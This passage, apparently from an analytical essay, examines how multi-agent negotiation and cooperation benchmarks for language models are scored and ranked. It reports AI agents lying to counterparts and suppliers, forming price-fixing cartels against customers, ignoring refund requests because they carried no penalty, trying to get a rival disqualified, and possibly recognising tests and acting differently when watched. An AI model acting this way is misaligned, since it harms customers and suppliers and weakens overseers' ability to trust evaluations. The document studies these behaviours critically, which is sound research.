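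Wording can affect results even when the rules stay the same. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a dilemma presented to models first as a story about a climate summit and then with explicit payoffs. When the payoffs were explicit, the models chose the self-interested solution 6.2% more often and reached the best group outcome 4.1% less often. These changes are far smaller than the effect of the new rules in *CoopEval*.

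### Counting the actions that helped

All of these tests compare one run with another. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the value of teamwork within a single run. Their benchmark has 100 main tasks in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills pursue a common goal over 25 to 55 rounds. The agents have nothing to bargain over, but researchers could use the same measure in a negotiation.

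The measure works backwards from success. If a team has to craft a magic staff, the action that completes the staff counts as a contribution. A language model then identifies which actions in the previous round made that one possible, such as handing over the wood, and repeats this for each earlier round back to the start. The score, which Shu and colleagues call causal collaboration effectiveness, is the number of contributing actions divided by the total number of actions. In one of their examples, a lumberjack supplies logs to a woodworker and a wizard, and 12 of the team's 27 actions contribute, for a score of 44.4%.

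A failed task scores zero whatever the agents did, which strongly affects the published averages. Dividing each average by the share of tasks completed gives the average score for completed tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Published score | Score in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
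| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

Shu and colleagues write that less than a third of the best model's actions contributed to completing tasks. But when that model's teams succeeded, about 62% of their actions contributed, and the figures for the other three models are similar. Most of the difference between the published scores comes from how often each model's teams succeeded, which the benchmark already reports separately.

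A high score doesn't require much collaboration either. Two lumberjacks who need ten logs could score 100% by cutting five each without communicating. A blacksmith who has to wait ten rounds for ore must still choose an action every round, and those actions lower the team's score even if waiting was right. Messages count as actions too, so a warning that saves a colleague a wasted trip helps the score only if the judging model detects its effect.

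The judging model answers narrow questions about cause and effect, which should make it more consistent than a model that rates teamwork from 1 to 5. But its mistakes can accumulate. If it recognises each link correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will trace a ten-link chain back to the start only about 60% of the time. It is most likely to miss the earliest actions, which in a team may well include the messages in which the agents agreed on a plan.

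## What conduct can a good score hide?

An agent can succeed by doing something its owner would object to. A seller who gets $80 for a chair by describing it accurately has the same payoff as one who gets $80 by inventing a rival bidder. Payoffs also leave out effects on people who aren't players, such as the customers of two shops that agree to raise their prices.

### Business-school cases

In *PieArena*, pairs of agents negotiate cases adapted from MBA courses, with up to six rounds of free-form messages. In one case, a recruiter and a candidate settle the salary, start date, location and other terms of a job. In another, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic than the firm about approval, so both can gain by shifting money from the upfront payment to the bonus. A third case is plain haggling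 between a homeowner and a contractor. A fixed formula turns the final terms into a payoff for each side, and if the talks fail, each side gets its fallback.

The benchmark measures both how much surplus a pair creates and how the two agents split it. If the recruiter's surplus is 60 and the candidate's is 40, the total is 100 and the recruiter's share is 60%. If the best possible deal was worth 125 in total, the pair achieved 80% of the possible surplus.

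In self-play, or "mirror-play" as the researchers call it, the total surplus matters most, because copies of one model can't outdo each other on average. In one of the job cases, 23 pairs of MBA students achieved 87% of the possible surplus. Among pairs of copies that reached a deal, GPT-5 averaged 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80%. Students also negotiated against GPT-5, which took 60% of the surplus in a property sale. In a job negotiation, the students took 54%, a lead small enough to be luck.

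The ranking comes from cross-play among 13 models, each of which met every other model six times in each role of each case. The ranking method resembles Bradley–Terry but uses shares of the surplus instead of wins:

expected share of agent 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + order + role))

Here θ is an agent's skill, and the other two terms correct for who speaks first and who has the better role. Between equally skilled agents in equal roles, the first speaker got about 47%. One of the two roles in the haggling case was worth about 62%. The method predicted shares better than Elo did.

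GPT-5 came first. The models ranked third to seventh were practically tied, since the skill gap between the top and bottom of that group predicts a split of 50.9% to 49.1%. These are four of the five:

| Agent | Rank | Skill (θ) | Lie rate | Correct calculations | Reputation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3rd | 0.010 | 33.9% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Grok-3 | 5th | −0.001 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 0.59 |
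| Grok-4 | 6th | −0.011 | 11.3% | 93.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7th | −0.025 | 39.9% | 94.6% | 0.64 |

Somebody choosing an agent by rank would treat Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro as interchangeable, although Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was more than three times as high. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as those two while getting most of their calculations wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash came fourth and calculated correctly only 12% of the time. The two agents in the table that lied most also had the best reputations. Language models assessed both lying and reputation from the transcripts, without knowing which model had written them.

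The profile also covers whether agents follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record in only 68.3% of cases, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct record. Such errors would be a nuisance for a company that feeds the record into other software, but they have nothing to do with honesty, so it makes sense to report instruction-following and honesty separately.

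Changing an agent's setup can alter its conduct while barely changing its score. The researchers reran every model with extra code that tracks the state of the talks and plans each round. GPT-4.1's skill relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from −0.066 to −0.063, but its lie rate rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. With the same code, Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1%.

In 3,270 deals over several issues, agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying (one standard deviation). A better reputation was associated with a smaller share, by about the same amount. These are only associations. An agent that bargains hard might lie more and get a larger share even if the lies didn't increase its share.

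All of these negotiations have two parties, and the researchers leave larger groups to future work. The formula for an agent's share works for any number of parties, and adding parties doesn't make a payoff more informative about lies. But it might change the link between lying and payoff. An agent with two counterparts can falsely tell each one that the other has already agreed. They can't easily check this if all talks are private, but if everyone reads the same messages, the lie fails at once, and the others may then make a deal that excludes the liar. In a two-party negotiation, the other party would have to give up the deal to exclude the liar.

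### Cooperating against the customers

When a negotiation has several parties, agents can also be honest with one another while harming somebody else. The clearest examples come from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents over long tasks. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, an agent starts with a vending machine and $500 and must try to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

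In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could write to a "management" address, which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one of the price agreements. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered undercutting competition rather than fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

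Over all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each agent joined, because an agent that joined few had few to break. It is also unclear that fewer breaches are better, because an agent that undercuts a price agreement betrays the other sellers but gives customers a lower price.

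Suppose 100 people each want a bottle of water, and competition would bring the price down to $1.60, giving the sellers a total profit of $10. If the sellers all charge $2.15 instead and everybody still buys, their profit rises to $65, and the extra $55 comes from the customers. If 20 people refuse to pay $2.15, the sellers make $52, which is $42 more than under competition. The other 80 customers pay $44 more in total, and 20 people go without water. The customers therefore lose more than the sellers gain, but a score based on the sellers' profit would still rise, and the result would look like a clear success for cooperation.

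A price agreement has the same form as a catch limit in GovSim, since each agent gives up what it could gain by undercutting or overfishing, on condition that the others do too. The catch limit preserves the fish stock, and GovSim has nobody outside the group whom it could harm. In the vending market, a price agreement makes customers pay more. A benchmark that rewards agents for sustaining cooperation can therefore train or select for both kinds of agreement unless it also records the effects on outsiders.

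Suppliers and dissatisfied customers are outsiders too. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. This was correct, since the final balance counts a refund only as a loss. Sol still won, so neglecting customers wasn't necessary for a high score. Opus also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing the products among the sellers.

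Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance when it ran a machine alone, with nobody to collude with. Some accounts of the July test instead give that figure as its average in the competition.

The same post describes a newer round of four Arena games in which none of the three agents colluded. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. A reader can't infer this conduct from the $164 gap between Opus and Grok or from the absence of collusion, so fair dealing with customers and fair dealing with suppliers need separate checks.

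A model can behave better while earning a lower balance, and a leaderboard would show only the lower balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored worse than its predecessors but formed fewer cartels, and that the company found no instances of the deception it had seen in those earlier models. But according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers about competing quotes and was the only one of three models in its Arena runs to initiate price-fixing.

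### Labelling persuasion, deception and coercion

Andon Labs looks for misconduct after a run has ended. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead assign a type of conduct in advance and measure what it achieves. They distinguish three types by how each changes the other agent's decision. Persuasion uses arguments or framings that the other agent comes to accept, deception uses false information, and coercion uses threats and imposed costs.

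In one experiment, two agents choose a meeting time on behalf of their users. In the baseline runs, one agent is told to negotiate fairly. In the other runs, it is told to get its preferred time by persuasion, by deception or by coercion, and for coercion it also has tools that can cause trouble for the other side.

Agents don't always follow their instructions, so language models grade each transcript. The graders check whether the agent attempted the assigned tactic and whether it did anything else, such as lying when it was only supposed to persuade. They count a statement about the world or the agent's own powers as false if it contradicts the scenario's documents. After the run, the researchers also ask the agent whether it said anything it believed to be false.

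Deception raised the first agent's average result, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.28 in the runs where the graders confirmed a clean attempt and by 0.29 in all runs with the deceptive instructions. Persuasion and coercion made almost no difference on average. Each got some agents the time they wanted, but more of the negotiations ended without a meeting, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The averages alone therefore don't show that both tactics changed how the talks went.

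The score measures only the first agent's result, so it doesn't reflect the inconvenience to the user who ends up with a bad meeting time. If a benchmark ranked agents by this score, deception would be the surest way to rank higher. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would choose to deceive, because the researchers told them to.

The measured effect of a labeled behavior also depends on which runs one counts. In the study's three oversight settings, where one agent asks another to approve a flawed request, coercion raised approval by 15 percentage points in runs labeled as confirmed attempts, but by only 6 in all runs with coercive instructions. Agents that follow such an instruction may differ in other ways from those that don't, and Smith and colleagues think that selecting runs by label overstates the effect of coercion.

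### How reliable are the labels?

A model acting as judge makes mistakes, and these matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the negotiations in which an agent lied and 10% of the honest ones. If an agent lies in 5% of its negotiations, the judge will flag 14%, and about two thirds of those will be honest. If another agent lies in 40%, the judge will flag 42%. The judge still ranks the two agents correctly, but only because its error rates are the same for both. If one agent's style led to more false flags, even the ranking could be wrong.

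*PieArena* compares its judges with a panel of other models and with human annotators, but notes that some bias may remain. The gap between 11% and 40% is probably too wide to result from that bias. I would put much less weight on the reputation scores, because most of them fall in a narrow range, from 0.56 to 0.65.

Where records exist, they are better evidence than a judge's impression. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier in Vending-Bench that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, and got a 40% discount. It had in fact been ordering from competitors, as Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, points out, and anyone with the order log can confirm this. But much of what negotiators say can't be checked against a log, and they seem to lie more when it can't. In *PieArena*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in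 the cases with several issues and 50.4% in the haggling case, where most arguments are claims about costs, urgency and other quotes.

Even a statement that is certainly false may be a mistake rather than a lie. Grok-3 got about 85% of its calculations wrong, so if it overstates what an offer is worth to it, it may have miscalculated. Smith and colleagues' follow-up question to the agent is meant to separate errors from lies, but an agent that lied during the negotiation may lie again in its answer.

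A single lie rate combines bluffing with more serious deception. In Diplomacy, misleading other players is an accepted part of the game. Many buyers would likewise expect a seller who would accept $60 to claim to need $70. Inventing a rival offer is more serious, and denying a term that both sides have already accepted would be misconduct almost anywhere. Benchmarks would be more useful if they counted false claims about an agent's own limit separately from false claims about facts, and stated which of them the rules allowed.

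The label "coercion" has a similar problem. A grader who literally applied a definition based on threats and losses would count both a buyer who says "Accept this or I'll buy elsewhere" and one who threatens to report the seller for something it didn't do. These are plainly different, since the first buyer is only using the right to walk away, which is what makes a negotiation voluntary.

### Conduct inside and outside a test

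Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" during its Vending-Bench runs, according to Claude World, which suggests it had at least some idea that the business wasn't real. The evidence is weaker for the July round. According to Vending Times (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson considers it unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

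If agents recognise that they are in a simulation, one can argue that their lies are harmless, like robbing a bank in a video game. Petersson's answer, as summarised by the Japanese technology site TechFeed, is that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that models can reliably do the same. An agent that treats a simulation as a game might treat a real business as one too. An agent could also behave better in a simulation than it would at work, if it suspects that the simulation is a safety test.

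The Arena's setup encourages ruthlessness. The agents' task is to make more money than the others, and appeals to management have no effect. In a version used for Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests for Anthropic. Results from such a setup are good evidence of what an agent can be pushed to do, but not of how often it would do so for an ordinary employer.

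This may be why different tests of the same model seem to give conflicting results. A few days before the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, as TechFeed notes. Both findings could be accurate, since Anthropic's audits and a highly competitive vending market put a model under different pressures. Researchers could learn more by running the same market with different instructions, including some that forbid price-fixing, or by comparing it with a market in real goods such as Project Deal.

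### The case for scoring outcomes only

One could argue that a benchmark should score only payoffs. A program can calculate a payoff exactly, and another team can check it, whereas conduct labels depend on a judge and on somebody's view of which bluffs are acceptable. And if lying is bad for business, it should lower the liar's payoff in a long enough game, because suppliers and partners will stop dealing with the liar.

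A score could include some of the harm it now leaves out. Andon Labs' simulation could calculate how much more customers paid than they would have under competition, and subtract unpaid refunds from each agent's balance. Researchers could also let suppliers share information about agents and refuse to serve any that had cheated one of them. Such conduct would then lower an agent's score without anyone having to judge its honesty.

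But this works only for harms that the designers thought of, and only if the consequences arrive before the game ends. In the July market, ignoring a refund request carried no penalty, and Opus 5 noticed this. A company that deploys such an agent could face a lawsuit years later, which a one-year simulation would not capture. And if a supplier ignores a quote that the agent invented and charges its usual price, every balance is the same as if the agent had told the truth, so only the transcript shows the lie.

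## Can one number rank these agents?

When researchers score only outcomes, not conduct, an agent's rank can still change even if the agent doesn't. It may rank higher because it had lucky runs, the scoring gives more weight to what it does well, or the pool contains many rivals it happens to beat.

### How much of a gap is luck?

In the original GovSim study, groups of GPT-4o agents survived in 8 of 15 runs and groups of Claude-3 Opus agents in 7. A common way to express the uncertainty in such small samples is the Wilson interval. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, it is

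(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 30% to 75% for GPT-4o and 25% to 70% for Claude-3 Opus. Two models that each survived exactly half the time would finish at least one run apart in 86% of such comparisons, so a one-run lead means almost nothing. If the true rates really were 53% and 47%, researchers would need about 880 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

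Counting agents instead of runs makes results look more certain than they are. The 15 GPT-4o runs contain 75 agents, and 40 survivors out of 75 would have an interval of only 42% to 64%. But the five agents in a run share one lake, so they all survive or all fail together, and one agent's survival already reveals that of the other four. Their catches are less closely tied. If agents play in groups of *m* and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, a standard approximation is

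effective number of observations = number of agents / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 1, the 75 agents count as 15 observations. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 25.

Plomecka and colleagues ran into this problem in Google DeepMind and Kaggle's games arena. In two of its ten games, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. The program that schedules matches counted each team game as four results, one for each pair of opposing players, so it stopped testing some pairs of models too early. In simulations of one of these games, a word game similar to Codenames, 1.68% of the model pairs that the program treated as nearly settled were in the wrong order. When each game counted once, the figure fell to 0.26%.

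The usual remedy is to resample whole games. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* did this for GovSim groups whose prompts told the agents how much they liked, trusted or followed one another. The researchers drew five runs from the five in each condition, allowing repeats and keeping all the agents and months of a run together, and recalculated the score. Each condition has only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so they could go through all of them.

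In groups of three Qwen-3-32B agents, friendly groups scored 24.7 points more than hostile ones on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −13.7 to +63.4. For GPT-4.1, the difference was 81.4 points, with an interval from 80.8 to 82.2. The second interval is probably too narrow. The GPT-4.1 runs within each condition must have been nearly identical, and resampling can't produce an outcome that didn't occur in the five runs. If an agent survives in all five runs, for example, every resample gives a survival rate of 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

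An average, such as Claude-3 Opus's average gain, can also hide a split between groups that survive to the end and groups that collapse early. Survival rate and average survival time together show some of this split. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o's seven failed groups lasted about six months on average and Claude-3 Opus's eight lasted between two and three, although the two models had almost the same survival rate.

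### Choosing the weights

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't show how much each measure should count. Suppose agent X scores 100 for survival and 20 for efficiency, while agent Y scores 60 and 70.

| Weight on survival | Weight on efficiency | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 76 | 63 |
| 56% | 44% | 64 | 64 |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 65 |
| 30% | 70% | 44 | 67 |

X leads whenever survival has more than five ninths of the weight. Equal weights put Y first, so they aren't neutral. A village that lives off the lake and a company with a one-year licence could reasonably choose different weights, and no experiment can show which are right. The village might do better to set a minimum, such as a survival score of 95, and rank the agents that meet it by efficiency. Only X would qualify, and a larger catch would not change that for Y.

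The way a table scales its measures also affects the ranking. Many composite scores rescale each measure so that the worst agent in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 100. If X and Y are the only agents, X gets 100 for survival and 0 for efficiency, Y gets the reverse, and equal weights produce a tie. If the pool also includes agent Z, which scored 0 for survival and 20 for efficiency, Y's rescaled survival rises from 0 to 60 and Y leads X by 80 to 50, although neither has played another game.

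### AgenticPay's GlobalScore

AgenticPay is a benchmark of 160 tasks in which agents negotiate over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartments. They look at product pictures and bargain over the price and other terms, such as the delivery time or the length of a lease. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, combine agreement, surplus, fairness and speed in a single score:

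score = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × Q + 10), where Q = 4 × r_b × r_s

Here *t* is the round in which the parties agree, and r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's surpluses, each divided by the largest total surplus that any contract could create. If the talks fail or the deal leaves either side worse off than no deal, the score is −15 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹), or about −2.6. The first 10 is a bonus for agreeing and the last 10 is a bonus for efficiency, but every valid deal gets both, so in practice they are one bonus of 20.

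The table shows first-round deals in a case where the best contract would create $100 of surplus.

| Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 1 | 100 |
| $60 | $40 | 0.96 | 96.8 |
| $90 | $10 | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| $30 | $30 | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| $100 | $0 | 0 | 20 |
| $0 | $0 | 0 | 20 |
| No deal | No deal | – | −2.6 |

A contract that creates every possible dollar but splits it 90–10 gets the same score as an even split that wastes $40. Using the product makes lopsidedness and waste interchangeable, which is defensible but not the only choice. Speed matters much less, because five extra rounds lower the score by only about 5%.

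The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3, which Liu and colleagues describe as well below the theoretical ceiling. On average, Gemini's agreed contracts created 67% of the maximum surplus, so the score does not mean that it achieved 42% of what was possible. If the parties had always split the surplus from these contracts evenly, the score would have been at least about 53, so uneven splits account for a good part of the shortfall.

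GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8, but for different reasons. Claude's contracts came within 5% of the maximum surplus 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. But Claude's deals were often lopsided, and 7.5% of its negotiations timed out, compared with 3.1% for GPT-5.4. Without the timed-out negotiations, Claude averages 37.8 and GPT-5.4 averages 36.8, so their ranking depends on how timeouts are scored.

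The score also fell from an average of 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Part of this drop may have little to do with bargaining, because the score also depends on who trades with whom. In a larger market, the formula divides by the surplus that the best possible pair could create. If that pair could create $100 and another buyer and seller could create at most $70, the second pair would score about 59 even with a perfect contract and an even split.

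The product of the two surpluses can't distinguish a poor deal from no deal and doesn't penalize stalling, so Liu and colleagues don't simply use it. They say standard welfare measures give consistent results. They also report separate scores for buyers and sellers, which make it possible to break down the composite score, as this section does.

### The weighted GovSim score

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the 100-point composite described earlier, which includes 25 points each for survival time, survival rate and over-usage. The researchers chose these weights to emphasise sustainability, which is reasonable for a shared lake. But survival time and survival rate overlap, so the same event counts twice.

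If a group's other measures stay the same, lasting eleven months instead of ten adds about 2 points, because each month is worth a twelfth of 25. Lasting twelve instead of eleven adds about 27, because the group also gets 25 points for full survival. The larger gain comes entirely from the length of the test, since the fish stock follows the same rules in the twelfth month as in the others.

A group that empties the lake in the first month, with equal catches of 20 tons each, scores about 17 points. Equality accounts for 12.5 of those points, or about three quarters of the score. A perfect group scores 100, about 83 points more. GPT-4.1's scores in friendly and hostile groups differ by 81 points, which is nearly that whole range, so the hostile groups must have collapsed early. A reader could see this directly from survival times but has to work it out from the composite score.

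### What copies do to a rating

Ratings avoid explicit weights, but the choice of games and rivals still weights the result. Suppose A beats B in 70% of bargaining games and B beats A in 70% of auctions. With one game of each kind, they tie. If the organisers add two lightly reworded versions of the bargaining game, A wins 60% overall and leads by about 70 points on the Elo scale.

Adding copies of an agent can also shift ratings. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and all three have equal ratings. Suppose three copies of B join, and every pair plays equally often. A then meets four opponents that it usually beats, while C meets four that it usually loses to. A's rating rises to about 70 points above C's, which predicts that A will beat C 60% of the time, even though C still beats A 60% of the time.

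Copies of an agent can distort the ranking when agents' strengths depend on the opponent or the task. If a single strength per agent explained all the results, copies would only add data. Real pools contain many closely related models. Of the 39 models in the Google DeepMind and Kaggle arena, 14 are from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 8 from Google and 5 from xAI.

A biased pool might also influence which models developers build. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept releasing models designed to top an Elo table. Each question tested a mixture of skills, and the new models improved mostly at the skill that came up most often, because that raised their average fastest. When the simulation also added questions that separated the existing models well, both models and questions became still more specialised. This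 was a simulation, so real developers may not behave this way.

### Can a better method ignore the copies?

One remedy is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses a game in which two players each secretly pick an agent and get its result against the other's pick. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing how often it picks each agent. In the cycle, each player picks A, C and some version of B a third of the time each, however many copies of B there are. Each agent's score is its average result against this mixture, so all three score 50%.

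The method assumes that opponents choose the hardest agents to face. If A beats every other agent only 51% of the time, both players always pick A, and every agent's score depends only on its games against A. A few lucky games could change which opponents the ranking depends on. The original version can also match agents against tasks, with a player that picks the tasks on which agents do worst. This prevents an agent from raising its score through easy, repetitive tasks, but a customer who mostly needs easy tasks done may prefer an ordinary average.

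Nash averaging works best when there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss. Liu and colleagues point out that in other games an equilibrium can be hard to compute and there may be several to choose from. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria.

The same difficulty arises in GovSim's fishing game, where agents share a lake. Meta-game analysis treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, and the goal is to find which choices would be stable. Suppose a saver always asks for 10 tons a month and a grabber always asks for all the fish in the lake. The table gives an agent's approximate catch over a year of the game.

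| Agent's type | With four savers | With four grabbers |
|---|---|---|
| Saver | 120 tons | 10 tons |
| Grabber | 60 tons | 20 tons |

A group of savers and a group of grabbers are both stable, because no member of either gains by switching to the other strategy. Which agent looks better depends on the group it is in.

Liu and colleagues developed methods that count copies once and pick a single equilibrium. One method starts with all distinct options equally likely and gradually lets each player favour the options that score highest. In an evenly mixed population of savers and grabbers, a saver would average about 17 tons and a grabber about 29, because a single grabber is enough to ruin a group. The method would therefore settle on grabbers, although five savers catch six times as much as five grabbers. This result is a sensible warning for someone who must send an agent into an unknown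 group, but it would be a poor basis for choosing agents for a fishing cooperative.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on a game simpler than the lake scenario, in which one player picks a question and two others pick models to answer it. A Gemini model judged the answers, and the researchers caution that it may favour other Gemini models. For group games, the table of results also grows very quickly as models and seats are added. With 39 models and five interchangeable seats, there are about 963,000 possible groups.

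Voting methods need much less data. They treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents, so a game with large payoffs can't dominate the result, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Under some voting rules, adding a copy of one agent can also change which agent wins. Suppose A finishes ahead of B in three games and behind B in two. Add a copy of B that always finishes just behind the original. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B moves into first place. A still beats B by three games to two in a direct comparison, but direct comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both rules also give a game extra weight if the organisers enter several versions of it, because each version gets a vote.

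### The case for leaderboards

A single score helps companies choose a negotiating agent, since few buyers will study fifty measures first. A single published formula also limits cherry-picking. Five different models each come first in at least one game in the arena, so without an overall table, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could each advertise a first place. If agents that do well on one measure usually do well on the others, combining the measures loses little information.

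Plomecka and colleagues' November 2026 results are the strongest evidence for this last argument. The 39 models played 147,015 games of ten kinds. Each kind has the same total weight in the rating, so poker, with 29,932 games, counts no more than chess, with 8,838. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. GPT-6 Luna is last with 78.

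To reduce the cost, the scheduling program assigns fewer games to pairs of models whose order already looks clear. The games cost $1.44 million, compared with an estimated $3.81 million for a full schedule. When the researchers replayed the program's rule on an earlier chess tournament with complete results, it used 24% of the games and put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the complete results.

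For 693 of the 741 pairs of models, the 95% interval for the rating difference excludes zero. If all 39 models were equally good, we would expect about 37 such pairs by chance. But the interval excludes zero for only 11 of the 38 pairs with adjacent ranks, so the leaderboard is much more reliable for telling strong models from weak ones than for telling 15th place from 16th.

Plomecka and colleagues also ranked the models in six other ways, including by average win rate, by average position and with all games pooled. These methods reversed the order of only 20 to 31 pairs, and no model moved more than five places. The same four models stayed on top under every method but one, and also when the researchers left out any one of the ten games. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular formula.

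### What the stability leaves open

All seven methods use the same ten games, so comparing the methods can't show whether these were the right games to use. Only one of the games is a negotiation, in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs. The researchers list multi-party and mixed-motive games among the areas to cover better in future.

Even in the bargaining game, each result counts only as a win, a draw or a loss. The higher payoff probably counts as the win, which would make failed talks a draw. An agent would then score better by refusing the smaller share of a good deal than by accepting it, as in SocialGym's token-splitting game.

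A stable overall rank can also hide large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first in six games and last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had overall ratings of 247 and 243 points. Against each other, Opus won 54 of 68 matches across four board games, while Sol won 118 of 200 poker games and did better at bargaining, with eight wins, two losses and twelve draws. In the November bargaining table, Sol is 12th and Opus 30th. That table is a better guide than the overall ratings for choosing an agent to negotiate.

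By November, the overall gap between these two models had grown from 4 points to 26, although neither had changed. Sixteen new models had joined, and Opus was no longer ranked in the word game. Among the 15 models that kept the same setup, the order hardly changed, but ratings shifted by −27 to +19 points. Another eight models got updated connecting software and gained 21 to 101 points. The average 95% interval is only about 14 points wide because it reflects chance variation between games, not the effect of different rivals or software.

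The rating also omits cost. GPT-5.5 ranks fifth and GPT-6.1 Sol ranks sixth, 5 points apart, but GPT-5.5 costs about 25 cents per turn and GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2.4 cents.

Plomecka and colleagues therefore publish a skill profile beside each rating. Fifteen game researchers and enthusiasts judged how much each game relies on each of six skills, such as planning, social reasoning and language, and a program combined their judgements with the models' results. The profile is more informative than a single number, but it doesn't test any skill directly. The language score, for instance, comes mostly from the word game. The program also rescales the scores for each skill so that the worst model gets the minimum and the best gets the maximum. A full score for social reasoning therefore means only that no other model in the pool scored higher.

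### What a fuller report would contain

A more useful report on a negotiating agent could still fit on a page. For an agent in GovSim, it might have these entries:

| Part | What to print |
|---|---|
| Measures | Survival rate, length of the failed runs, total catch, each agent's gain, stock after the last harvest, broken promises |
| Intervals | A range for each measure, calculated from whole runs |
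| Partners | Separate results with copies, with unfamiliar agents and with one grabber |
| Controls | The same group without discussion, one agent deciding every catch, and a program that always takes a tenth of the lake |
| Setup | Model version, number of prompts tried, memory, rules and cost per run |
| Sample runs | Three complete runs drawn at random, plus the best and the worst |

Readers can judge the other figures by comparing them with the controls. With five agents and a full lake, the simple program, which is one line of arithmetic, keeps the lake full and catches 120 tons per agent. A language model that catches 66 tons does worse than that program. Readers can use the sample runs to check for things the measures missed, such as a lie or a misread rule. Researchers should draw most of these runs at random, because even an agent that fails half the time will have an impressive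 run.

If a buyer also wants a single number, the researchers can add one, provided they print the weights and the point at which the ranking changes. The order of agents X and Y changes when survival has a weight of about 56%.
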